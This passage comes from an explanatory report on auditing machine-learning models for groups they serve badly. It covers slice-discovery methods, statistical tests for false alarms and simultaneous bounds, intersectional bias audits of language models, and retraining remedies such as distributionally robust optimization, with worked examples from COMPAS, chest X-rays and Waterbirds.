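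*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes the main methods. GEORGE reduces the tested model's own embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the inputs within each class. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. It groups pictures with similar mistakes, then looks for phrases that lie close to each group. HiBug2 and related methods first generate attributes for the pictures, then check the model on combinations of those attributes, much as SliceFinder does with a table.

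Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, works only with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size or the picture's background, and use only those predictions to choose an answer. CB-SLICE changes the concept predictions one at a time to see which affect the answer most, then clusters the misclassified pictures by those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which pictures belong to it.

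They tested the methods on four collections, each with two known problem groups. In Waterbirds, for instance, these are land birds pictured over water and water birds pictured over land. The table shows results for models trained to predict concepts first and answers second. The first number is the share of a cluster's ten most typical pictures that belong to the known group, and the second is the share of the whole cluster:

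| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |
| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
| HiBug2 | 20% / 25% | 55% / 51% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 56% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 4% | 0% / 9% | 20% / 10% | 5% / 1% |
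| Simple clustering (k-means) | 11% / 3% | 17% / 13% | 21% / 16% | 5% / 8% |

Domino's result on Waterbirds shows how typical examples can mislead. Nearly three quarters of the top ten pictures came from the known group, but only 17% of the whole cluster did. A description based on those ten pictures would not have fit most of the cluster.

CB-SLICE did best almost everywhere, but it had two advantages. It clusters only misclassified pictures, and if most mistakes come from the known groups, even a random sample of mistakes will match those groups well. Its concept labels also included the attributes behind the planted problems, such as the background in Waterbirds. If the cause were missing from the concepts, CB-SLICE could not identify it.

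The scores also overstate how well every method works, because the researchers matched each known group with whichever cluster fitted it best. In practice, an evaluator doesn't know the groups and has to decide which clusters are worth investigating.

CB-SLICE found a plausible cause for some mistakes. In one cluster, the model called land birds water birds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized were water birds. The model classified about 80% of all land birds over water correctly, so the background alone did not explain the errors.

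Clusters can also reflect how the method formed them. In the earlier chest X-ray search, grouping patients by the model's predictions produced much of the difference in accuracy. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the groups such methods find in medical images may mean little to doctors.

### Comparing two language models

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They represent each word by the probability each model gave it and an embedding of its context. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learns 3,000 features and describes each word with a few of them. They keep the features on which the two models clearly differ, and a third language model labels each feature from the words that fit it best.

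They tried this on two older model families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was much worse than the original at predicting text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, including conversational phrases. In both families, the larger model was better at vernacular and nonstandard spellings, which could matter to people who write in dialect.

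As a check, Tjuatja and Neubig used features to predict which of the two larger models would write certain words or symbols more often, and six of eight predictions were correct. The automatic labels were less reliable, so the researchers rewrote inaccurate ones by hand and discarded features that made no sense to them. The method only shows where one model does better than another, so it can miss text that both handle badly.

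### Whether people describe the clusters correctly

A cluster is useful only if someone can describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. The model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 pictures, with the model's misses marked, and wrote what kind of picture they thought the model had trouble with. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random misses.

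The researchers then gathered pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the same object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random misses | 35% |

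Only Domino did significantly better than random misses. The students found the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random misses, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 pictures, compared with 9 for random misses. But descriptions that fitted more pictures were not more likely to be correct. Among those that fitted at least 15, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for the two methods overall.

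This happens because the methods select for errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of trains, whether or not there is snow, and a tool collects 20 pictures of missed trains in snow. People who see these pictures will conclude that the model does worse on trains in snow, although its miss rate is the same there, because the pictures leave out all the snowy trains that the model detected.

Students who saw the same pictures often disagreed as well. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30%. Experts might do better on pictures from their own field, but the selection problem would remain.

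Later evidence on interpretation is more limited. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four practitioners in a comparison preferred its tool to an earlier version on every criterion, including how coherent and useful the slices were. Their preferences don't show whether they reached correct conclusions.

Some newer tools involve people during the search. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users mark an area on a map of the pictures, save it as a possible slice and test their idea about it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check whether individual examples belong to a slice and uses the answers to improve the search. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) starts from a description and collects every example that fits, including those the model got right, which avoids the problem with the snowy trains.

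*GH-ESD* (2025) generates possible descriptions automatically, but acknowledges that its list may be incomplete.

### Choosing a method

An evaluator who has a table of attributes can start with AFISP's first step to check for a problem, then run a lattice search with at least three conditions if the number of attributes allows it. Adding a tree is useful when age or another continuous attribute may matter. For images or text, the evaluator would do well to label a few likely attributes first, because a rule is easier to check than a cluster. Whichever method is used, the evaluator needs to test the resulting description on new data that includes everyone who fits it.

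| Method | Data needed | Kind of group found | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the worst subset (AFISP) | Losses and a table of attributes | Short "and" rules common in the worst subset | None for the rules | Misses some groups, and the rules take in many well-served people |
| Lattice search (SliceFinder) | Losses and attributes in categories | "And" rules up to a set length | Checks every rule up to that length, except inside slices already reported | Long, repetitive lists that may omit a worse group inside a broad one |
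| Tree (FairTree) | Signed errors and attributes of any type | Separate groups with cut-offs taken from the data | Limits false alarms from each test | Misses interactions when no single attribute has an effect |
| Mixed-integer optimization | Yes-or-no outcomes or errors, and attributes in categories | One "and" rule | Highest size-weighted gap in the sample, if the software finishes | Overlooks small groups |
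| Clustering (GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino) | Embeddings and the model's errors | Similar pictures or texts | None | People describe the cluster wrongly |
| Named concepts (HiBug2, CB-SLICE) | Attributes or concept labels for each picture | Combinations or clusters with named traits | None | Cannot name a cause missing from the list |
| Model comparison (BehaviorBox) | Text and two models' word probabilities | Contexts where one model predicts better | None | Labels need correcting by hand, and failures that both models share stay hidden |

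## Checking that a discovered group is real

A search returns the groups with the worst measured results, and some of those results are due to chance. In the earlier example, there are 1,024 groups of ten people, and the true error rate is 15% in every group. The chance of six or more errors in a given group is only about 0.14%, but among 1,024 groups, an average of 1.4 will have that many. An evaluator who reports the worst group will therefore probably announce an error rate of 60% or more, although the model serves every group equally well. If the evaluator then tests ten new people from that group, the model will make 1.5 errors on average.

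Selection also exaggerates real problems. Suppose 24 of the groups have a true error rate of 30% and the rest stay at 15%. Fewer than half of the groups with six or more errors would then be among those 24, and the ones that are would have an observed error rate of at least 60%, double their true rate.

Fixed thresholds don't help, because the number of groups that exceed them by chance depends on group size. A rule such as "investigate any group at least 20 points above the average" would pick out about 50 of the 1,024 groups by chance, but almost none if each group had 100 people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes arbitrary thresholds for this reason and proposes a test that adapts to each group's size.

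### Gaps that are too large on average

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summaries of unfairness, including the largest gap between any group and the average, come out too high. They give an exact formula for one summary, the variance of the results across groups:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example above, every group has the same true error rate, so the measured standard deviation of about 11 percentage points comes entirely from sampling. Sampling error can also distort a comparison of two attributes. If an evaluator divides the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the model will seem less fair by language even if the true differences are the same.

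The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the sampling variance from the measured variance across groups. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, needs a second correction because each resample adds noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy. In 1,000 trials, the standard 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the first correction. With the second correction, they contained it more than 99% of the time.

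Another experiment used a model trained to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between races and between age groups in the share of high earners the model detected, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, so there was too little data to tell whether the differences were real. The correction applies only to the overall spread, so it can't be used to decide how much to discount the result for the worst group.

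### New data and shuffled errors

The simplest check on a single group is to search for it in one part of the data and test it on held-out data. The evaluator then has only one group to test, so an ordinary significance test works. If the model makes six or more errors on ten new people from the group, luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Checking a discovered group on held-out data works only once. An evaluator who sees the group fail the check and goes back for another candidate has started to search the held-out data as well. Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for each step. If a ten-person group is split in half, five people are left for the search and five for the check.

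A permutation test uses all the data for the search and measures how bad a group luck alone would produce:

1. Record the highest error rate in any group.
2. Shuffle the errors at random among all the people, without changing who belongs to which group.
3. Record the highest error rate again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Check whether the real figure is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

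In the example, about three quarters of the shuffles would produce a group with at least six errors, so finding one in the real data means little. A group would need eight errors out of ten to pass. That threshold protects against false alarms but also hides real problems, because a group with a true error rate of 60% would reach it only 17% of the time.

Shuffling assumes that, if groups made no difference, any person's result could equally have been anyone else's. This assumption fails when one person supplies many cases, as in the speech recordings that Herlihy and colleagues reanalyzed. The evaluator would have to keep each speaker's clips together when shuffling those recordings.

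### Limiting the share of false alarms

A test that allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm is stricter than an evaluator needs when a flag just leads to a closer look. An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged groups that are false alarms, averaged over many audits. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from each group's p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the group were not really worse off. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one for which

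p-value ≤ q × (rank / number of groups)

where q is the limit on the false discovery rate. It flags that group and every group ranked before it.

Suppose q is 10% and four of ten groups have p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.014 and 0.03, while the other six have p-values of 0.2 or more. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags all four groups. A stricter test that divides the 10% equally among the ten groups would flag only the two with p-values of 0.01 or less.

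In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) applied this procedure to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They used records of 6,781 people and about 50 groups that combined race, sex and age. They flagged a group if its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above the average. With q at 10%, about nine in ten flags should be correct.

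Earlier work had found that COMPAS more often wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk. The audit traced this disparity mainly to younger Black defendants, but it also flagged nearly every other group under 25. An audit by race alone would not have shown how much age mattered.

The company behind COMPAS preferred a different measure, the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffended. Cherian and Candès calculated with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, which supports the company's claim that a high-risk rating is no less reliable for Black defendants. But they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 because each group's share was more than 5 points below the average.

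The guarantee on false flags holds only in large samples. Cherian and Candès prove it for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups when each case is either right or wrong. The proof also assumes that the evaluator knows the average used for comparison, which Cherian and Candès had to estimate for COMPAS. In their simulations, the false discovery rate still stayed well below the limit.

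### Bounds for every group at once

Certifying that a group is well served requires stronger evidence than flagging it as possibly badly served, because a false certificate can do more harm than a false flag. Cherian and Candès therefore calculate bounds for every group in the collection that are all correct at the same time, with a set probability such as 95%. An evaluator can then pick any group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

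Their method resamples the data many times. In each resample, it finds the group whose gap has moved furthest from its measured value, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest movements gives a single multiplier, t. For groups above a chosen minimum size, the lower bound is roughly

measured gap − t × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss and n is the number of people in the group.

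A lower bound on a group's true error rate is its measured rate minus t standard errors. For 95% confidence, t is about 1.64 when testing one group and about 3.9 when testing 1,024 separate groups. Suppose the overall error rate is 15% and a group of 400 people has a measured rate of 25%. If it were the only group tested, the lower bound would be about 22%. If it were one of 1,024, the bound would be about 18%, which is still above the overall rate. When groups overlap, their results tend to move together, so t is smaller.

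Below the minimum size, the margin grows much faster, quadrupling each time the group's size halves, so the bounds for tiny groups are usually too wide to be useful. The evaluator can still include these groups. The collection of groups can even be infinite, such as all possible age ranges, if the rules that define them are simple enough.

In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès tested prediction intervals meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 ranges of an input that ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the intervals contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2.

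This guarantee also holds only for large samples. In a simulation with a target of 90%, the bounds were all correct in 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in 88% of trials with 1,600. With 100 cases, the bounds certified only 15% of the ranges that should have been certified, compared with 74% with 1,600 cases.

Cherian and Candès criticize worst-case measures such as W_α because the worst mix of cases may be a poor guide to the changes that actually occur once a model is in use. They extend their bounds to smooth reweightings of the data, so an evaluator can examine any particular mix. This is more useful for a hospital that knows which patients it will treat, but less useful for finding out whether the model already fails somebody, since that does not depend on how the mix will change.

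### Decoys for language-model errors

JANUS, which *Measurement Under Selection* introduces, is a procedure for testing suspected patterns in a language model's errors. The evaluator first lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the text is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. JANUS then works as follows:

1. On the discovery set, calculate the gap in error rate between questions with each property and questions without it.
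2. Make decoys by taking a property and shuffling its yes and no labels among the questions. Calculate their gaps too.
3. Choose the smallest threshold at which the decoys suggest that at most 10% of the selected properties are false findings.
4. Confirm a selected property only if its gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

Suppose six of ten real properties and eight of 200 decoys pass a threshold. The pass rate for decoys is 4%, and at that rate about 0.4 of the ten real properties would pass by chance. That is about 7% of the six selected, so the threshold is acceptable.

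The researchers tested JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In a controlled task that required finding codes in linked tables, the model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. It was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five were versions of the long-chain problem, and the sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in the tables. Because the researchers had built the long-chain difficulty into the task, the test shows that JANUS can find a very large effect but leaves open whether it can discover an unknown one.

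JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115 questions). In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with many named things in the text, but the difference was only 5 points on the holdout set, so most of the original gap may have been luck.

The decoys gave no advantage over standard permutation tests. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% and the same holdout check, those tests confirmed the same six patterns and none on the benchmarks. They also raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of the LongBench v2 trials, compared with 1.4% for the standard tests. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to about 4%. An evaluator with a fixed list of properties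 might as well use the standard tests.

### Why finding nothing does not clear a model

The researchers also simulated how often JANUS would confirm one real pattern. In the simulations, the model had an error rate of 40% on questions without a certain property and a higher rate on the half of the questions that had it:

| Size of audit | Confirmed, 5-point gap | Confirmed, 10-point gap | Confirmed, 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
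|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled task | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Even with a true gap of 10 points, JANUS would miss the pattern more than 96% of the time because the samples are too small. With 80 discovery questions, about 40 have the property and 40 don't, so the standard error of the gap is about 11 points. An ordinary test of one pattern would need about 385 questions of each kind to detect a 10-point gap 80% of the time. Allowing for 1,024 patterns would raise that to about 1,200 of each kind.

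Even with more data, JANUS would ignore any holdout gap below 10 points and test only the properties on the list. It confirmed nothing on LongBench v2, but that doesn't refute the slice with a 93% error rate that SliceLine found there, because that slice combined three properties and JANUS tested them separately.

To clear a model, the evaluator has to show that its true error rate is low in each group, and finding no significant gaps doesn't show that. Suppose the model makes no errors on a group of ten people. Its true error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. If the group is one of 1,024 and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the bounds for all of them hold at once, that upper bound rises to 63%. Showing that a single group's error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 people, even if the model gets all of them right.

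Himmelreich and colleagues warn that if a test presumes a model is fair, a company can benefit from not collecting more data, because more data might expose a problem that a small sample hides. In their experiments, however, collecting more data from the worst-scoring group and training on it generally improved the score, because the model became more accurate.

An inconclusive result still leaves a decision to make. According to *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026), most audits that account for uncertainty report it but give no guidance on whether to repair the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. If mistakes could be serious, a wide interval that includes an unacceptable error rate is a good reason to collect more data before release.

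### Badly served, or worse than the separate traits predict?

A well-confirmed result can support the claim that the model serves a combined group badly, the claim that the group does worse than its separate traits predict (an interaction), or both. Microsoft's results for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* supported both.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes additive and interactive models of intersectionality and places most AI research closer to the additive model. Many auditors nevertheless call a result intersectional if a group with both traits is further from a reference point than either trait alone would put it. Rahul and colleagues show that separate effects can easily meet this criterion without interacting.

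In the earlier example, being a woman separately adds three points of anxiety and being Muslim adds four points of depression, so a Muslim woman is five points from the reference person in straight-line distance. The usual criterion flags this group because five is more than either three or four. An additive test compares the group with the position predicted by the two separate effects, three points up on anxiety and four on depression, and finds no difference.

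The usual criterion can also miss a real interaction. Suppose that being Muslim instead lowers the anxiety rating by four points. Without an interaction, the model would then rate a Muslim woman one point below the reference. If an interaction moves that rating by 1.5 points in either direction, the group is at most 2.5 points from the reference. This is less than the four points for being Muslim alone, so the usual criterion does not detect the interaction.

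### An audit of 13 language models

Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 fictional Indian people, combining gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They asked 13 open models and one closed one to answer 82 questionnaire items about each person, covering personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. They tested the 738 pairs of traits that at least 50 of these people shared. Their additive test has four steps:

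1. Fit a regression that gives each trait its own effect and includes no interactions.
2. For each pair of traits, measure how far the average answers are from the regression's prediction.
3. Build 2,000 artificial datasets with no interactions by keeping every prediction and randomly flipping the sign of each person's leftover difference from it.
4. Flag a pair if its distance, adjusted for group size, is larger than the largest distance in 95% of the artificial datasets.

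On average across the 13 open models, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of the pairs (about 52) and the additive test flagged 3.0% (about 22). Only about nine pairs were on both lists, so besides flagging too many pairs, the usual criterion missed more than half of the ones it should have flagged.

To find out which list was more reliable, they built 150 datasets in which traits had separate effects but no interactions, then planted interactions to see whether the tests would find them:

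| Test | Chance comparison | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Correct flags, after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion | Shuffle identities among people | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Usual criterion | Flip the leftovers | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Additive test | Flip the leftovers | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Shuffling people's identities removes the separate effects as well as the interactions, so it tests only whether identity matters at all, and almost any pair with two strong separate effects will pass. Flipping the signs of the residuals fixes these false positives, but the usual criterion still misses most of the interactions. The 84% figure is somewhat optimistic, because the planted pattern copied pairs that the additive test had already flagged in real answers.

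The additive test raises more false alarms when answers are whole numbers, as they are on real questionnaires. It should flag anything in only 5% of datasets without interactions, but it did so in 20.0% of those with rounded answers. This figure excludes pairs where rounding alone should produce a detectable interaction. Including those pairs, as the researchers' preregistered plan requires if read literally, raises it to 40.0%. The published alternatives they tested on rounded answers raised false alarms in at least 73% of datasets.

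Rounding creates interactions because two small effects can together push an answer over a boundary. If the underlying score is 2.2 and each trait adds 0.2, either trait alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3.

Whether two traits interact in their effect on a model's error rate can depend on whether their effects are added or multiplied. Suppose the error rate is 10% for people with neither trait, 20% for people with either one alone and 40% for people with both. Each trait alone adds 10 points, so adding the effects predicts 30% for people with both, and the observed rate shows an interaction of 10 points. But each trait alone also doubles the error rate, and multiplying the effects predicts 40%, which leaves no interaction. An evaluator who reports an interaction therefore has to say whether it is on the additive or the multiplicative scale.

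In the real answers, gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the strongest interactions in every model, but they were small in practical terms. A typical model gave queer transgender people anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate traits predicted. Rewording the prompts weakened or eliminated this reduction in most models. Only about half of all flagged pairs were significant again in a new sample of fictional people, so a pair flagged once still needs confirmation.

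The audit also shows how a negative result can mislead. No pair involving caste was significant in more than four of the 13 models, but the caste groups were small, and 47 combinations of caste and class had too few people to test. The researchers then changed only the caste and class labels in otherwise identical descriptions, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, and found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

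None of this measures harm. The people are fictional, so there are no correct ratings from which to calculate the models' loss, and an interaction can make a group look better off as well as worse.

### Why W_α counts both kinds of harm

W_α depends on how often the model is wrong about people, whether or not their separate traits predict it. Suppose that four equal groups have neither of two traits, only trait A, only trait B, or both:

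| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Additive prediction for both | Interaction | W_α at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | +20 points | 30% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% | −20 points | 30% |

All three models are wrong about 30% of the people with both traits, but a search for harmful interactions would flag only Model 2. It would pass Model 1, although that model is wrong three times as often about people with both traits as about people with neither. It would also pass Model 3, which has a 30% error rate for three quarters of the people.

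A wrong drug dose is equally dangerous to the people affected in each case, but the interaction matters more to an engineer looking for the cause. The engineer can study each trait separately in Model 1, but in Model 2, tests on people with only one of the traits would show nothing wrong.

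## Improving the model for the people it fails

Once an evaluator has confirmed that a model fails some group, the developer can collect more data on that group, give the model a feature it lacks, switch to another model, retrain for the worst case, or stop using the model on those people. The right choice depends mostly on why the errors occur. Some errors can't be reduced with the information the model has.

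### Can the errors be reduced?

Comparing the model's errors on training cases and new cases from the same group can help the developer find out why it fails that group. If the model does badly on both, it is probably too simple or lacks some information. If it does well on the training cases and badly on new ones, it was probably trained on too few people from that group.

Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest testing whether a different type of model or a richer set of features narrows the gap. For warfarin, four types of model did about equally badly on the 5% of patients for whom each performed worst, so switching between them would not have helped.

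The developer can find out whether more data would help by retraining the model with increasing amounts of data from the group. Suppose the group's error rate is 30% with 500 of its members in the training data and 25% with 2,000. If the part of the error that more data can remove halves each time the data quadruple, that part was 10 points with 500 members and 5 points with 2,000. The other 20 points will remain however much data the developer collects. A hospital that needs an error rate of 15% would have to look for a new feature or another model instead.

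| What the developer finds | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| High error on the group's training cases as well as on new ones | A more flexible model or a new feature |
| Low error on training cases, high error on new ones | More data from the group |
| Another model does better on the same people | Switch models, comparing W_α as well as the average |
| Many of the group's recorded answers are wrong | Correct them before retraining |
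| Experts with the same information disagree too | Gather different information, or restrict use |

For medical images, Bissoto and colleagues choose a remedy based on how the trait that defines the group relates to the disease. If the trait is medically relevant, such as age or weight, they suggest recalibrating the model for that group. If it distorts the image, as the direction of the X-ray beam does, the clinic can take another image. If it is a misleading cue, as a pacemaker might be, the developer can retrain the model using group labels.

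They also recommend sending patients from badly served clusters to a specialist, which a hospital can do immediately. In one cluster, mostly men with a high body mass index (BMI), the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts. In another, mostly older patients, it found 17%. But a rule based on those descriptions would refer the wrong patients, because across the whole test set the model found about the same share of enlarged hearts in patients with a BMI over 40 (47%) and patients over 60 (45%) as it did overall (47%). Because the clusters depend partly on the model's predictions, the hospital would have to refer patients by their cluster or find a better description first.

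### More data from one failing group

Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the deterioration model with more and more patients from the worst group that AFISP found, those with anemia and nonspecific lung disease, while keeping the rest of the training data fixed. The group's AUROC rose from 0.81, and with 2,000 training cases it was comparable to that of many other groups on AFISP's list. The AUROC for all patients rose too.

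They conclude that more data would largely fix the gap. However, every group on that list was below their standard of 0.944, so this group probably still was too. The extra patients also came from other hospitals in the network, whereas the original model was trained on patients from only one, so part of the improvement may come from learning how the other hospitals treat and record patients. Adding the same number of patients without these illnesses from those hospitals would have separated the two effects.

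### Retraining on a discovered group

If more data are unavailable, the developer can make the existing cases count differently. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set. In the simplest version, Group DRO, the set consists of named groups, and training minimizes

max over groups of (average loss in the group)

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case. Bissoto and colleagues used slice discovery to create these labels, marking each chest X-ray by whether it belonged to the discovered group that contained many pacemakers. They used no pacemaker labels in training or tuning. After retraining, the model's balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill patients the model finds and the share of healthy patients it clears.

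This shows that a discovered group can substitute for a label nobody recorded, but the evidence is weak. If half of the 200 test images with pacemaker labels came from ill patients, a gain of 3.2 points would be about six images.

### When badly served users leave

Methods for training without any group labels go back to Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They were concerned with services that retrain on their own users' data. People whom the service serves badly tend to leave, so their group supplies less of the next round's data. Training that minimizes average loss then gives the group less weight, and the model serves it even worse. In their model of this loop,

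group's users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

Even a fair starting point can be unstable. Suppose two equally large groups need the answers −1 and +1, and the service must give everyone the same number. The loss is the squared error, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). The answer with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1 and keeps 37% of each. If the first group falls by chance to 49% of users, the best answer moves to 0.02, closer to what the larger group needs. The service then keeps 35.3% of the smaller group and 38.3% of the larger one. If equal numbers of new users join each group, the smaller group's share falls to 48.9%. The imbalance grows by about a tenth each round at first, and the service eventually suits only one group.

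Hashimoto and colleagues replace the average loss with

C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η

where C is larger when the smallest group to be protected is smaller. Cases with a loss below the threshold, η, have no influence on training, and cases above it count for more the higher their loss. The result is an upper limit on the average loss of every group above the minimum size, so lowering it protects groups that nobody has identified. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if this limit stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the minimum, though they concede that the condition is hard to check in practice. In a simulation with two groups, average-loss training usually failed one of them after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept its accuracy at about 80%.

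Hashimoto and colleagues also tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They built ten systems, one with average-loss training and one with DRO for each of five mixes of the tweets. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. With DRO, median satisfaction among workers typing African American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for workers typing Standard American English tweets.

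The departures were simulated, and the workers were typing tweets they had been given, so the study doesn't show that real users would have stayed. Satisfaction ended up higher for African American English than for Standard American English, apparently because people valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference that training loss did not capture. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have faced discrimination.

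### Training on the expected loss

Hashimoto and colleagues use each person's actual loss, so their method targets the joint worst case, which noise can dominate. Duchi and colleagues instead train for the marginal worst case. Training for this case is harder than measuring it, because the conditional risk changes whenever the model does.

They assume that similar people have similar expected losses. During training, their method can move loss from one case to another, at a cost that rises with the distance between them. In simplified form, it minimizes

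η + (1/α) × [√(average of (smoothed loss − η)₊²) + s × average of (distance × loss moved)]

where s sets how costly it is to move loss. Suppose a model is wrong about one of ten nearly identical patients. Spreading that loss over all ten costs almost nothing and leaves each with 0.1, which may be below the threshold. If the model is wrong about six of the ten, spreading the loss leaves each with 0.6, and training still concentrates on them. When s is zero, the method becomes average-loss training. When s is very large, no loss moves and the method targets the joint worst case.

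Duchi and colleagues tested this on COMPAS data, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They split the test data by one trait at a time and recorded the error rate on whichever side did worse. The table shows averages over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets:

| Split by | Error, average-loss training | Change with joint DRO | Change with marginal DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
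| Young | 44.6% | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Old | 37.7% | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| Black | 37.7% | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +9.6 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +9.2 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanor | 37.6% | +9.0 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO made every result worse. Marginal DRO brought small gains in six of the seven splits, but not in the one with the highest error. The paper's text reports the largest gain as 3%, for young against old defendants, but this doesn't match its table. None of the splits combined two traits, so we can learn little from the test about intersectional disadvantage.

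Joint DRO sometimes helps. On a task where people had rated the similarity of word pairs, it cut the error on the hardest 5% of pairs by nearly half compared with average-loss training, and marginal DRO cut it further.

The main drawback of marginal DRO is that it needs a variable for every pair of training cases, or n² in total. That means 25 million variables for 5,000 people and about 32 billion for the 178,684 training images in the chest X-ray study. The theoretical guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of attributes grows. With nine attributes, halving the guaranteed error would take about a thousand times as much data. Duchi and colleagues found much better results in simulations, where marginal DRO beat both alternatives with 50 attributes and more than 1,000 cases.

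### A second model that sets the weights

Using a second model to weight the cases is a way to ignore isolated errors that takes less computation. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train a learner and an adversary in turn. The adversary uses each case's features and correct answer to give more weight to the kinds of cases the learner gets wrong, and the learner then minimizes the weighted loss. Because the adversary has only these inputs, it can't easily single out errors scattered at random.

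They removed race and sex from three datasets and used them only to check the results. The AUROC for the worst-served group was as follows:

| Training method | Income (Adult) | Law school (LSAC) | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUROC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

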